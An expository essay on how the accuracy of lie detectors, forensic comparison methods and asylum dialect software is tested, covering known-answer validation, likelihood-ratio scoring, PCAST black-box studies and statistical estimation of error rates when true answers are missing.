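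This is a fair reply to the claim that the polygraph works only on students in a laboratory. However, the confession problem would also make the polygraph look better in real cases than in experiments, so we can't tell from the difference between 0.64 and 0.76 which side is right. Honts and colleagues considered comparing studies by how they had confirmed guilt, which might have helped, but the real-case studies were too alike in this respect. One of the three also works for Converus, which sells a lie detection test based on eye measurements.

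There are now many more studies, but the average has changed little and the main disagreement remains. In *A critical examination of Iacono and Ben‐Shakhar's critique of Ginton's innovative technique*, Ginton (2020) defends a way of estimating accuracy from real cases without relying on confessions, which Iacono and Ben‐Shakhar reject. The American Polygraph Association (2011), the examiners' professional body, requires its members to use validated techniques that reach set levels of accuracy. The value of that rule depends on the quality of the validation studies, some of which rely on confessions.

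### The iBorderCtrl trial

Between 2016 and 2019 the EU funded iBorderCtrl, a project meant to speed up checks on travellers from outside the EU. Before the journey, a traveller would answer questions from an animated border guard through a webcam. Software would look for signs of lying in the traveller's face and pass a risk score to a human guard, who would make the decision.

*Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes the developers' first experiment with the lie detector. Thirty-two volunteers each packed a suitcase. Fifteen packed ordinary holiday things and answered as themselves. The other 17 received a false name and life story, and a helper hid something forbidden in their luggage, such as soap powder posing as drugs. Everyone then answered thirteen questions, including "What is in your case?", spoken by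 a synthetic voice over a still picture of a guard.

The software tracked 38 features of the face, such as whether the left eye was half closed, and cut the videos into about 86,600 one-second slices. A neural network scored each slice from −1 (truthful) to +1 (deceptive). The developers averaged the scores over each answer and treated an average very close to zero as undecided.

The network was right about 96% of the time when it was trained on some slices and tested on others from the same people. When it was tested on people who were not in the training data, it was right for about 76% of the truthful material and 74% of the deceptive material. The 96% figure means very little, because each volunteer either lied or told the truth for the whole interview. A network that had learned to recognise a volunteer's face could get the answer right without detecting any sign of lying.

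The second figure comes from nine pairs of people, with individual scores between 10% and 100%. The network got more than half of the material right for 13 of the 18 test subjects. A coin toss would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so there may be a real signal, but the evidence for it is weak. The signal could also come from something other than lying. Seven of the ten women were in the deceptive group, so a program that labelled every woman a liar and every man truthful would have been right about 19 of the 32 volunteers, or 59%. The liars also had to remember an invented life, and an honest traveller struggling with a foreign language might look similar.

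O'Shea and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data and an unbalanced group, and call the work a first stage. They argue that the software doesn't depend on any particular theory of facial expressions, because the network learns which combinations of movements matter. Minkin and Brandner (2024), in *Borderline decisions*, reply that psychologists disagree about whether tiny facial movements reveal lies or only suppressed emotions. But they accept that a disputed theory would matter less if the system were accurate enough.

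Untrained people spot lies about 54% of the time. One study found that trained parole officers reached 76.7%, slightly better than the software, but that study is a weak benchmark because Honts and colleagues summarise a much larger literature in which police officers and other professionals do no better than anyone else. If the software really were right 75% of the time with travellers, it would probably beat most border guards.

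Even then, if only ten in every 1,000 travellers lied, about 97% of the people it flagged would be honest.

### The lawsuit over the project's documents

iBorderCtrl also ran tests in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. When researchers asked for the project's documents, they received hundreds of pages, many of them completely blacked out, according to The Intercept (2019). Patrick Breyer, a digital rights activist who became a member of the European Parliament, had asked for them too. The EU's research agency refused most of his request in January 2019, and he sued.

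According to De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, the EU's General Court partly annulled the refusal in 2021 because the agency hadn't examined the request fully. Breyer appealed for fuller disclosure, arguing that the public had an overriding interest in checking whether the technology was scientifically sound and reliable. The Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in September 2023. It accepted that publicly funded research can create a genuine interest in disclosure, but held that this alone doesn't outweigh the developers' commercial interests. The General Court had also reasoned that the project's duty to publish its results was enough for scientists and the media.

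That reasoning looks weak in hindsight, because Minkin and Brandner reported in 2024 that the results of the tests in the three countries were still not public. Patrick Breyer says in *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research* that the released documents prove everyone involved knew the lie detector would be illegal and unethical to use. The EU AI Act now classifies lie detectors for migration authorities as high-risk.

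Even the missing results might not have shown how accurate the software was. Unless the travellers were volunteers playing assigned roles, nobody could have said which of them had lied.

### Reading eyes and voices

*Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues, 2026) reports much better figures. Twenty volunteers took a key from a lecturer's jacket, got into his laptop and copied the questions for an exam, while 19 others waited. All 39 then looked at pictures of details from the theft, such as a black bag, mixed with pictures of similar things. Someone who recognises the bag tends to look at it differently, even if he tries not to. Software that analysed eye movements classified 94.9% of the volunteers correctly, compared with 88.2% for an ordinary polygraph examination.

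The polygraph figure leaves out five people about whom the examiner couldn't decide. Counting them as failures would lower it to 77%. But each volunteer accounts for more than two percentage points, and the researchers developed the classifier on this same small group, so its score might fall with new people.

More importantly, this kind of test detects recognition, not lying. It needs a detail that the examiner knows and an innocent person doesn't. Police may have one if they know what a thief took. An asylum office checking whether soldiers beat a man in a particular cell doesn't know what the cell looked like. It could show him pictures of his home town, but he might recognise them from the internet, or fail to recognise a street that war has destroyed.

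Voice tools have a worse record. Voice stress analysis looks for tiny tremors that supposedly appear when somebody lies. O'Shea and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, say the weight of the research shows that it does no better than chance. Their paper reports only somewhat better results for newer voice software. In a 2016 research competition, programs that analysed recordings scored about 67% on a measure that averages the success rates for liars and truthful speakers, where guessing would score 50%.

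### Language models reading statements

A language model can judge a written statement without a camera or sensor. Its developers might say that it can assess a whole story and compare it with information about the country, whereas older tools measure tremors and eyelid movements.

This confuses checking whether a statement is true with judging whether the speaker is honest. A model with data showing that the militia had left the district before the fire can classify the woman's statement as probably false, but that doesn't show whether she believes it. Judging her honesty would require some sign of lying in the text, such as missing detail. But the wording of an asylum file comes partly from the interpreter and the official who typed the record, so an answer may be short only because the interpreter summarised it.

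Developers can easily collect thousands of true and invented stories from volunteers, and a model may do well on them by learning how people invent that kind of story. A more useful test would train the model on false opinions and imaginary holidays, then try it on false accounts of arrest. The iBorderCtrl network scored about twenty points lower when tested on new people, with nothing else changed. The loss could easily be larger with a new kind of lie, a new language and a much more serious reason to lie, and an average score from familiar stories would not show it.

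### Software that compares asylum accounts

Some software looks for similar or conflicting text rather than judging honesty. The Dutch immigration service, for example, has used a search program called Case Matcher to find earlier files that resemble a new one. Such programs typically list each document's words or phrases, give more weight to rare ones, and rank the earlier files by how much they share with the new one. Other tools could compare one applicant's interviews and flag a date that changes between them.

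There are reasonable arguments for such tools. An officer can't remember ten thousand files, and some people sell ready-made stories to asylum seekers. A comparison tool could also help an honest applicant by finding earlier cases that describe the same attack.

An alert shows only that two texts are alike. Two applicants may have bought the same story, but they may also have fled the same village, used the same interpreter or had the same official write up their interviews. An applicant may even describe a real arrest in borrowed words because a friend told her that officers believe that version. Similarly, a changed date can come from a lie, a bad memory or a conversion between calendars.

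Large files also make chance matches likely, as they do in face searches, so an honest account may resemble one of the thousands of old ones it is compared with.

Unlike a lie detector, this software can be tested on most of the claims made for it. An office could plant copied passages in a few hundred old files, rewording or translating some, and count how many the program finds and how many untouched files it flags. Officers can also check an alert by comparing the two passages behind it, whereas nobody can check a score for eye movements this way.

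That test would measure whether the program finds copying. To learn how often a copied passage means a false claim, the office would need applicants whose true histories it knew. It couldn't use its own refusals for this, because the alerts would have influenced them.

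## What does a good test with known answers look like?

An asylum office can't use its own refusals as the right answers when it tests software, so somebody has to collect cases where the truth is known from another source. Researchers who compare voices for the courts have worked out how to do this in more detail than anyone in language analysis. Their usual task is to judge whether a voice in a recording, such as a threatening phone call, is the suspect's. *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) sets out a procedure that grew out of a two-day meeting of twelve specialists. It covers only software that reports likelihood ratios, but most of the steps would suit a dialect program too.

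### The steps

The tester first writes down two hypotheses that can't both be true. For the phone call, either the suspect made it or somebody else did. For the woman whose dialect report read "85% Gulf", either she grew up in Damascus or she grew up in a Gulf state.

"Somebody else" could be anybody, so the tester also has to choose the relevant population, which is the group the speaker would come from if the first hypothesis were false. If the caller is clearly a man from Yorkshire, that group might be men from Yorkshire. In the asylum case, it is people who might falsely tell a German official that they grew up in Damascus. This choice affects how hard the test is. Dialect software would probably do very well at telling people from Damascus and Casablanca apart, but might struggle with Damascus and Amman. An office that tested only the first pair could accurately report an excellent score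 even if the software often confused the second.

Next the tester collects recordings of both kinds, from people for whom the correct answer is certain. The software must not have been trained on any of these speakers, because the results would then look too good. The iBorderCtrl lie detector, for example, did much worse on people it had not been trained on.

The recordings should also resemble those in real cases. Morrison and colleagues list many things that change how a voice sounds on a recording, including background noise, the telephone line, illness, emotion and the length of the speech. A test of DIAS would therefore use two-minute picture descriptions recorded over the asylum office's telephones. But few volunteers will be as nervous as a real applicant.

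The system must not have access to the right answers during the test. Afterwards the tester reports errors separately for each condition and group, since one program may be more accurate than another on clear recordings but less accurate on noisy ones.

Morrison and colleagues say that an examiner should not run the comparison when no suitable test recordings exist. An asylum office that followed this rule would not use dialect software on a Yemeni who grew up in Djibouti until it had tried the software on people with similar histories. Whether test recordings are similar enough is a matter of judgement, and Morrison and colleagues want examiners to tell the court this and describe the recordings so that another expert can disagree.

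### Scoring by likelihood ratio

A percentage of right answers treats a hesitant mistake and a confident one alike. Morrison and colleagues recommend a score called the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily:

Cllr = ½ × [ (1/Ns) × Σ log₂(1 + 1/LRs) + (1/Nd) × Σ log₂(1 + LRd) ]

Here Ns is the number of test pairs in which one person made both recordings, and LRs is the likelihood ratio the system gave for each of them. Nd and LRd are the corresponding values for pairs from different people. Σ means the sum over all pairs of that kind. For a same-speaker pair, a ratio of 1,000 adds almost no penalty, a ratio of 1 adds exactly 1, and a ratio of 1/1,000 adds about 10.

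Suppose a test has ten same-speaker pairs and ten different-speaker pairs, and the system gives a ratio of 10 to every same-speaker pair and 1/10 to every different-speaker pair. Each penalty is log₂(1.1), or about 0.14, so Cllr is also about 0.14. Now suppose the system gets one different-speaker pair wrong and the other 19 answers stay the same.

| Ratio given to the one wrong pair | Penalty for that pair | Cllr |
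|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1.13 |

The system is right about 19 out of 20 pairs in every row. But in the last row its Cllr is above 1, which is the score of a useless system that always gives a likelihood ratio of 1, and a higher Cllr is worse.

Morrison and colleagues argue that 1 is the only threshold with a logical justification. A system that scores 0.9 mostly produces ratios near 1, but several weak pieces of evidence that point the same way can add up to a strong case. Using such weak evidence works if the reader knows that a ratio of 1.3 changes very little. DIAS's percentages would be riskier to use this way, because an officer doesn't know the starting shares behind them.

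A Cllr below 1 doesn't guarantee good calibration either, so they also ask for a Tippett plot, a graph of every ratio the test produced. If those ratios ran from 1/1,000 to 100 and the real case gave 10,000, the examiner should suspect a mistake, such as using test speakers from the wrong population.

Testers can check an expert's verbal scale in a similar way. In *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, most examiners who compared one pair of photographs reported "strong support" for the view that both showed the same person. The likelihood ratio calculated for that pair was about 27, but a European guideline reserves "strong support" for ratios of at least 10,000. With prior odds of 1 to 100, a ratio of 27 gives a 21% chance that the photographs show the same person, and a ratio of 10,000 gives a 99% chance.

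Not everyone accepts that one procedure suits human experts. *What does method validation look like for forensic voice comparison* (Kirchhuebel, Brown and Foulkes, 2023) proposes testing the competence of each analyst who works by ear and by measuring sounds. After Morrison criticised this, they replied in *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023) that the idea of a single acceptable way "defies common sense". They have a practical point, because an analyst who spends days on each recording can't judge hundreds of test pairs. But a competence test is informative only if the testers know the answers, so the two sides differ mainly about its size and scoring.

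### The ISO standard

The International Organization for Standardization has since published ISO 21043, a forensic standard in five parts. Part 3 covers validating methods, and use of the series is voluntary (NIST, *ISO 21043 Standards*). Part 4, on interpretation, came out in June 2025 and applies to human judgement as well as statistical models (ISO, 2025). NATA, Australia's accreditation body, has begun to accredit laboratories to the series (*Raising the Bar*, 2026).

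Part 4 requires examiners to assess likelihood ratios, but it also permits a categorical opinion, such as "this gun fired this bullet", when the examiner judges that the observations would be impossible under any alternative. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026) object in *The Trojan Horse of ‘Impossibility’* that this lets an examiner rule out every other gun in the world without having tested them. They have a good case, since no finite test can show that an error is impossible. A method that makes no mistakes in 100 independent trials could still reasonably have a true error rate as high as 3%, and with only ten such trials the rate could be as high as 26%.

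### Foundational validity and black-box studies

Those two figures come from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which examined the methods US crime laboratories use to match fingerprints, bullets, bitemarks and other traces. Its 2016 report to President Obama, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, introduced the term "foundational validity". A method has it if studies have shown that an examiner gets the same result when she repeats a comparison, that different examiners agree, and that they are right often enough for the purpose. PCAST used a separate term, "validity as applied", for whether a particular examiner used the method properly in a given case.

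A tester can check the analysis of one person's DNA step by step, but not a firearms examiner's judgment by eye that two bullets came from the same gun. For methods that rely on such judgments, PCAST wanted black-box studies, in which many examiners judge many samples of known origin and researchers count the wrong answers without asking how the examiners reached them. PCAST's model was an FBI fingerprint study with 169 examiners and 744 pairs of prints. Each examiner judged roughly 100 pairs, according to *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019).

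PCAST's requirements for such studies go beyond those for voice comparison. Even the people the examiner deals with must not know the answers. The researchers must fix their analysis in advance, have no stake in the outcome and share their data, and separate groups must reach similar results. The Nuremberg evaluation of DIAS, which is still unpublished and is so far the only outside evaluation, does not meet the requirements for shared data and similar results from separate groups.

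PCAST rejected experience as a substitute for such tests, because examiners rarely learn that they were wrong. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified to an error rate of one in 11 million cases. The FBI had made about 11 million identifications in eleven years and knew of one mistake, so he was assuming that every mistake had come to light.

Bitemark analysis did worst by these standards. The few existing studies typically found false positive rates above 10%, and examiners could not even agree on whether a wound was a human bite. Fingerprint analysis passed, although PCAST wanted jurors to hear that the method's false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 18, according to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. Firearms analysis fell short because PCAST found only one appropriately designed study.

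### The objections to PCAST

Prosecutors and police rejected much of this immediately. Reason, a US magazine, reported that Attorney General Loretta Lynch would not adopt the recommendations on admissibility and that the FBI disputed many of the scientific claims. The Justice Department explained its objections more fully in 2021.

It first argued that PCAST was wrong to treat these methods as measurement, because an examiner compares patterns by eye and states a conclusion in words. This objection is weak, because a home pregnancy test can also give its result as "pregnant" or "not pregnant", and people still want to know how often it is wrong.

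The department also said that there is no single recognised way to validate a method, and that PCAST had turned its criteria into an all-or-nothing list. This objection is stronger. A study run by a laboratory with a stake in the result, for example, is weaker evidence than an independent study, but it is still evidence, and a reader can allow for who ran it.

Its last point was that no single error rate applies to all laboratories, examiners or cases. That is true, and PCAST partly agreed, since it wanted each examiner tested on samples like those in her casework. But if rates vary, a court needs more tests, with results for different examiners and kinds of sample. According to the Innocence Project's *Scientists Join the Call to Retract Flawed Department of Justice Statement* (2021), the Union of Concerned Scientists and others have urged the department to withdraw its statement.

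### Undecided answers

Examiners can usually answer "inconclusive" as well as "match" or "exclusion", and the error rate depends on how researchers count inconclusive answers. Suppose examiners make 1,000 comparisons in which the two samples come from different sources, and report 10 false matches, 300 inconclusives and 690 exclusions.

| Treatment of the 300 inconclusives | Calculation | Error rate |
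|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 10 / 1,000 | 1% |
| Leave them out | 10 / 700 | 1.4% |
| Count them as errors | 310 / 1,000 | 31% |

PCAST preferred to leave inconclusive results out of the error rate, because the evidence against a defendant normally comes from a comparison in which the examiner reached a conclusion. It gave the extreme example of a method that yields 990 inconclusives, 10 false matches and no correct results. Dividing by all 1,000 comparisons gives an error rate of 1%, although all 10 conclusions were wrong.

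Counting inconclusive results as errors measures how often the method fails to clear an innocent person. That rate matters to the innocent person, but this way of counting treats an honest "I can't tell" the same as a false accusation and would encourage examiners to guess. In language analysis, it would have penalised the two counter-experts who said that nobody could place a speaker on one side of the Karabakh border.

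A likelihood ratio avoids some of this trouble because inconclusives can stay in the totals. Suppose 60% of same-source comparisons give a match and 10% are inconclusive, while 1% of different-source comparisons give a match and 30% are inconclusive. A match is then 60 times as probable if the sources are the same. An inconclusive is three times as probable if the sources are different, so it is mild evidence in the suspect's favour. A test of dialect software could treat "other dialect" reports the same way, instead of counting them as right or wrong.

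### The dispute over firearms studies

The largest dispute about undecided answers concerns firearm comparisons. In a study by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory, examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases that the researchers had fired from known guns. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021) reports false positive rates of 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases. The FBI's laboratory has relied on this study to tell a court that qualified examiners have a very low false positive rate.

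Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, point out that such studies almost always count inconclusive answers as correct. The main US testing company for crime laboratories counted them as errors until about 1998, and high error rates in firearms tests seem to have contributed to the change. Experts still disagree about how to count them. The FBI/Ames results suggest that examiners may be reluctant to exclude a gun they can't fire themselves. Many of their inconclusive answers on different-gun pairs may therefore be exclusions they didn't want to commit to, which would make it more reasonable to count them as correct.

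Khan and Carriquiry give the examiners the benefit of the doubt on this and still don't trust the error rates, because the examiners tested may not represent those who testify. Examiners volunteered for the studies, and the FBI/Ames study accepted only members of a professional association who worked in accredited public laboratories. Khan and Carriquiry found the CVs of 60 firearms experts in a legal database, and only 38% were both members of the association and public employees. The 60 were not a random sample, but they show that the study left out many experts who testify. They don't show whether those experts make more errors.

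Missing answers are another problem. Participants often return only some of their comparisons, and Khan and Carriquiry found evidence that those who make the most errors also skip the most items. The effect could be large, because a few people can make many of the errors. Six examiners made 33 of the 112 errors in the FBI/Ames study, so it would have counted only 79 if those six had not volunteered.

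### Where the known answers come from

Firearms researchers know the right answers because they fired the guns. Testers of dialect software can't control where speakers grew up, so they have to rely on some record that a speaker spent their childhood in Damascus, for example.

A passport doesn't show where its holder learned to speak. Records of schooling and of the family's former addresses would be better evidence, although refugees who fled in a hurry seldom have them.

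Self-reported origins are cheaper to collect but not always true. In 2011 a teenager told Berlin officials that he had lived wild in a forest for about five years and knew little about where he came from. Foulkes and colleagues recount that a photograph eventually identified him as a Dutch hoaxer. Even refugees with protected status may misreport their origin. Someone who gave a false origin in her application has a strong reason to repeat it to a researcher, because she could lose that status if the truth came out.

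Another expert's opinion is the weakest source of known answers, unless the expert uses a much better method. The FBI once used DNA to test hairs that its examiners had matched under a microscope, and in 11% of the matches the hairs came from different people. The DNA tests could reveal these errors because they are far more reliable than microscopic comparison, but a linguist who listens to the same two minutes of speech as the software has no such advantage.

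Even rare errors in the labels distort the results. Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and the labels are also right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The tool and the labels agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%), so the tool scores 82% instead of its true 90%.

If the tool's errors are not independent of the errors in the labels, the test can overstate the tool's accuracy. A tool that learned from the same linguist who wrote the labels might copy all of his mistakes. It would then agree with every label but be right about only 90% of the speakers.

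Wrong labels distort the results most for the rarer answer. Suppose 900 of 1,000 speakers are Syrian, 100 are not, and the labels are again 90% right in both groups. The labels then mark 90 Syrians and 90 non-Syrians as "not Syrian". A perfect program would call half of those 180 people Syrian, and its testers would wrongly conclude that it accepts 50% of false claims.

### People unlike those tested

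Suppose a test of dialect software has none of these faults. It includes 1,000 speakers whose backgrounds are known for certain, 20 of them from Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria, and the software gets all 20 right. With so few speakers, its error rate for people from that city could still reasonably be as high as 14%, however good its overall score is. Testing 500 more people from Damascus wouldn't reduce that figure.

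Testing more speakers from Deir ez-Zor would give a more precise error rate, but only for people like them. If they all moved to Germany as adults, the test doesn't show how well the software works on someone who left at six and went to school in Istanbul. The 14% allows for bad luck in drawing 20 speakers from a group, but not for a group that nobody sampled. A tester may have reasons to expect similar results, such as research on how children's accents change after a move. Those reasons can support using the software on such people, but they don't measure how often it would be wrong about them.

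Volunteers also have no reason to disguise their speech. A tester could pay some of them to imitate a Syrian accent and count how many fool the software, but an applicant who has practised for months may do it better than a volunteer who tries for an afternoon. The results apply only to the version tested, so BAMF would have to repeat the test whenever it retrained its models.

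## What can be learned about errors when the true answers are missing?

Known-answer tests are slow and expensive, and an asylum office may use its software for years before anybody runs one. In the meantime it collects thousands of recordings, software reports and decisions, and sometimes a second opinion on the same person. Statisticians, mostly in medicine, have worked out how much can be learned about error from such records. Some of their methods give only a firm minimum for the error rate. Others give a full estimate but depend on an assumption that is often doubtful for software that judges people.

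### Why past decisions cannot serve as labels

The easiest check is to compare the software's reports with the office's final decisions. Imagine that BAMF, the German asylum office, replaced its dialect software with a coin toss without telling its officers, and that the results contradicted the claims of 500 of 1,000 applicants. Contradictions make officers suspicious, so suppose they refuse 60% of the applicants whose results contradict their claims and 5% of the others. They then refuse 300 of the first 500 and accept 475 of the other 500. The coin tosses match 775 of the 1,000 decisions, and anyone who took the decisions as the right answers would report that the tosses are 78% accurate.

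The office could remove this influence by showing officers the software's results only after they had decided, for a few months. The decisions would still contain mistakes, though, and comparing a tool with wrong decisions usually makes it look worse than it is. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, describe the same effect in medicine, where a computer's diagnoses seem less accurate if researchers assume that the physician is always right.

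Treating an imperfect test as the truth can cause large errors in estimates of how accurate other tests are. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated patients who each took five tests for an infection. One was a laboratory culture that missed about a third of the infected. When the analysis treated the culture as perfect, it underestimated by at least 10% the share of healthy people whom the other four tests correctly cleared.

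Appeals correct only some of these mistakes. An appeal may overturn a wrongful refusal, but applicants do not appeal against decisions in their own favour, so a false claim that the office accepted will usually stay in its records as true.

### When two tools disagree

If the software says that a recording is Gulf Arabic and a linguist says that it is Levantine, at least one of them is wrong. Nobody needs to know where the speaker grew up to see this. Over many recordings the same reasoning gives a minimum. If two tools answer the same question and differ in a share d of cases, then:

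error rate of the first tool + error rate of the second tool ≥ d

If two tools disagree in 30% of cases, their error rates add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is wrong in at least 15% of cases.

BAMF could apply this rule to recordings it has already stored. It has retrained its Arabic models at least twice, in 2021 and 2023, and could run the old and new versions on the same recordings. If the two versions differed on 12% of the recordings, at least one version would be wrong on at least 6% of them. The comparison wouldn't show which one, and BAMF has used both on real applicants.

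Totals alone can sometimes show that two programs disagree. In 2022, 22% of the software's reports did not support the applicant's account. If a second program's figure for the same people had been only 5%, the two programs would have differed on at least 17% of them.

The rule can also reveal inconsistencies in published figures. According to the Nuremberg evaluation, the software was right 86% of the time and human experts just under 77%, so their error rates add up to slightly more than 37%. If both judged the same recordings, they can't have disagreed on more than that share of them. A higher disagreement rate in the unpublished white paper would mean that something was wrong with the scoring.

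*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this kind of reasoning into a "no-knowledge alarm". In its example, a panel of researchers and the language model GPT-4 each judged 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the better answer or calling a tie. The panel called ten ties and GPT-4 called three. If eight pairs really were ties, GPT-4 missed at least five of them. If only three were, at least seven of the panel's ties were wrong. A program can check every possible number of true ties and of wins for each side in this way. It raises the alarm if no combination would let both judges reach a minimum standard that the user has set.

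Maura Grossman, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, co-directs a Canadian project to build a free tool that helps courts recognise AI-generated evidence. Several algorithms examine an item and vote on it. According to CityNews' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (2026), Grossman has tried the tool twice in real situations, and both times the algorithms couldn't reach enough of a consensus to be helpful. She says this is partly because social media sites compress images and probably strip out their metadata (the stored details of how and when someone made the file), so the version that reaches a court is very different from the original.

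The two failed votes are useful because disagreement between algorithms reveals errors even when the true answer is unknown. If four algorithms classify a photograph as genuine and three classify it as fake, at least three of them are wrong. A court that had bought only one of the seven would have received a definite answer and no warning that others disagreed. Two attempts are far too few to show how often this happens.

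### When two tools agree

Agreement rules out much less than disagreement does. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that if two tools give the same answer in every case, they could have any score, from right about everybody to wrong about everybody.

Agreement is reassuring only if the tools make their mistakes on different people. Suppose one tool is wrong 10% of the time and the other 5%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong together in only 0.5% of cases. If the first tool repeats every mistake of the second, both are wrong in 5% of cases, which is ten times as many. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for a yes-or-no question:

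share in which both are wrong = e₁e₂ + r × √(e₁(1 − e₁)) × √(e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates, and r is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated. If two tools are each wrong 20% of the time, both are wrong in 4% of cases when their errors are unrelated, and in about 15% when the correlation is 0.7.

Language models' errors can be strongly correlated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a set of models on legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

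Using more accurate models doesn't seem to solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models made more similar mistakes than inaccurate ones. It also found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between them.

An office that buys its second tool from another supplier may still find that both tools make the same errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested a similar approach with 15 language models from five families. With one of their two methods for reading a model's judgement, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with the other method that share rose slightly.

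Two dialect programs would probably also share errors because both would analyze the same recording, such as two minutes of speech from a woman who grew up in Damascus and then worked in Kuwait for ten years. If her vowels have shifted, a program from any supplier may classify them as Gulf.

### Estimating error rates from patterns of agreement

Some statisticians have nevertheless tried to estimate full error rates from agreement. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, did this for medical records that lacked the patient's true answer. The calculation starts with a provisional answer for each patient, such as the one most observers gave, and scores every observer against it. It then gives more weight to the observers who scored well, updates the provisional answers, and repeats these steps until the figures settle. Statisticians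 call this a latent class model because each case's true class is latent, or hidden.

Hui and Walter showed that two tests can be enough if researchers use both of them in two populations with different base rates. Each person has one of four results: both tests positive, only the first, only the second, or neither. The four shares must add up to 100%, so each population supplies three independent figures and two populations supply six. There are also six unknowns, which are the false positive and false negative rates of each test and the base rate in each population. The equation for a double positive, for example, is:

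share with both positive = p(1 − b₁)(1 − b₂) + (1 − p)a₁a₂

Here p is the base rate, a₁ and a₂ are the false positive rates, and b₁ and b₂ are the false negative rates. The first part covers sick people whom both tests detect, and the second covers healthy people whom both tests wrongly flag.

Hui and Walter's example used results from two tuberculosis skin tests, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in a school district in the southern United States and at a Missouri sanatorium.

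| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

From these eight counts they estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of infected people and the Tine test 3.1%, and that 2.7% of the school group and 72% of the sanatorium group had the disease. Other researchers had tried both tests on 362 patients with tuberculosis proved by bacterial culture. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of them and the Tine test 3.3%, which is close to the estimates.

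The equations also have a second solution, in which nearly all the people counted as healthy in the first are sick and both tests are almost always wrong. Researchers rule it out by assuming that the tests are better than chance, an assumption that is probably safe for dialect software.

The other assumptions are harder to meet. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, which uses the method, lists three. The base rates must differ between the populations, each test must have the same error rates in both, and the two tests must err independently.

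An asylum office might apply the method by treating its software and its linguists as the two tests, and people who claimed to be from Damascus in two different years as the two populations. The share of false claims may well differ between the years. But if most of the false claimants were Egyptian in one year and Jordanian in the next, the software's false negative rate would also change, because Jordanians, unlike Egyptians, speak Levantine Arabic.

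Independence is the weakest assumption. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. A linguist and a program judging the same recording are much more closely related. In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025), Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues consider the assumption plausible in some settings but unsuited to sets of programs, whose answers are likely to be correlated.

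A small calculation shows the damage. Two tools are each wrong in 20% of cases, and in 15% of cases both are wrong. Each is then wrong alone in 5% of cases, so on a yes-or-no question they differ in 10%. An analyst who sees only this 10%, and assumes that the tools have equal and independent error rates e, will solve:

2e(1 − e) = 0.10

The estimate is about 5%, a quarter of the true rate. It gets worse as the tools share more of their errors, even though each tool's own error rate is the same in every row of this table.

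| Both wrong | Tools differ | Estimated error rate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent) | 32% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 11% | 20% |
| 15% | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| 19% | 2% | 1% | 20% |

The disagreement rule holds throughout. In the third row, it implies only that the two error rates add up to at least 10%, while they actually add up to 40%.

Using more tests gives an analyst extra data for checking the assumption that their errors are independent, but the usual checks work badly. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 data sets with four tests, two of which tended to miss the same sick people. A model that assumed independence typically put the share of sick people these two tests detected about nine percentage points too high, and in some settings about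 40. The standard checks identified the right pair of tests in only 10–12% of the data sets and wrongly flagged the other two in 50–65%.

This probably happens because the model counts agreement between the related tests as evidence that both are accurate, and so attributes their disagreements with the other tests to errors in those other tests. This would be a serious problem for an asylum office that compared two dialect programs with one careful linguist. If the programs shared their errors, the linguist could appear to be the least accurate of the three.

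Keddie and colleagues recommend models that allow for related errors even when researchers are unsure that any exist, because doing so loses little precision. But in their simulations, one test's errors were unrelated to those of the rest. An office would need similar evidence that doesn't depend on speech, such as an identity card that the applicant's brother showed when he applied.

### Checking only some of the cases

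Offices sometimes establish the truth about an applicant, usually because something made them suspicious. The checked cases therefore have verification bias, as do the polygraph confessions and the eight Dutch language cases.

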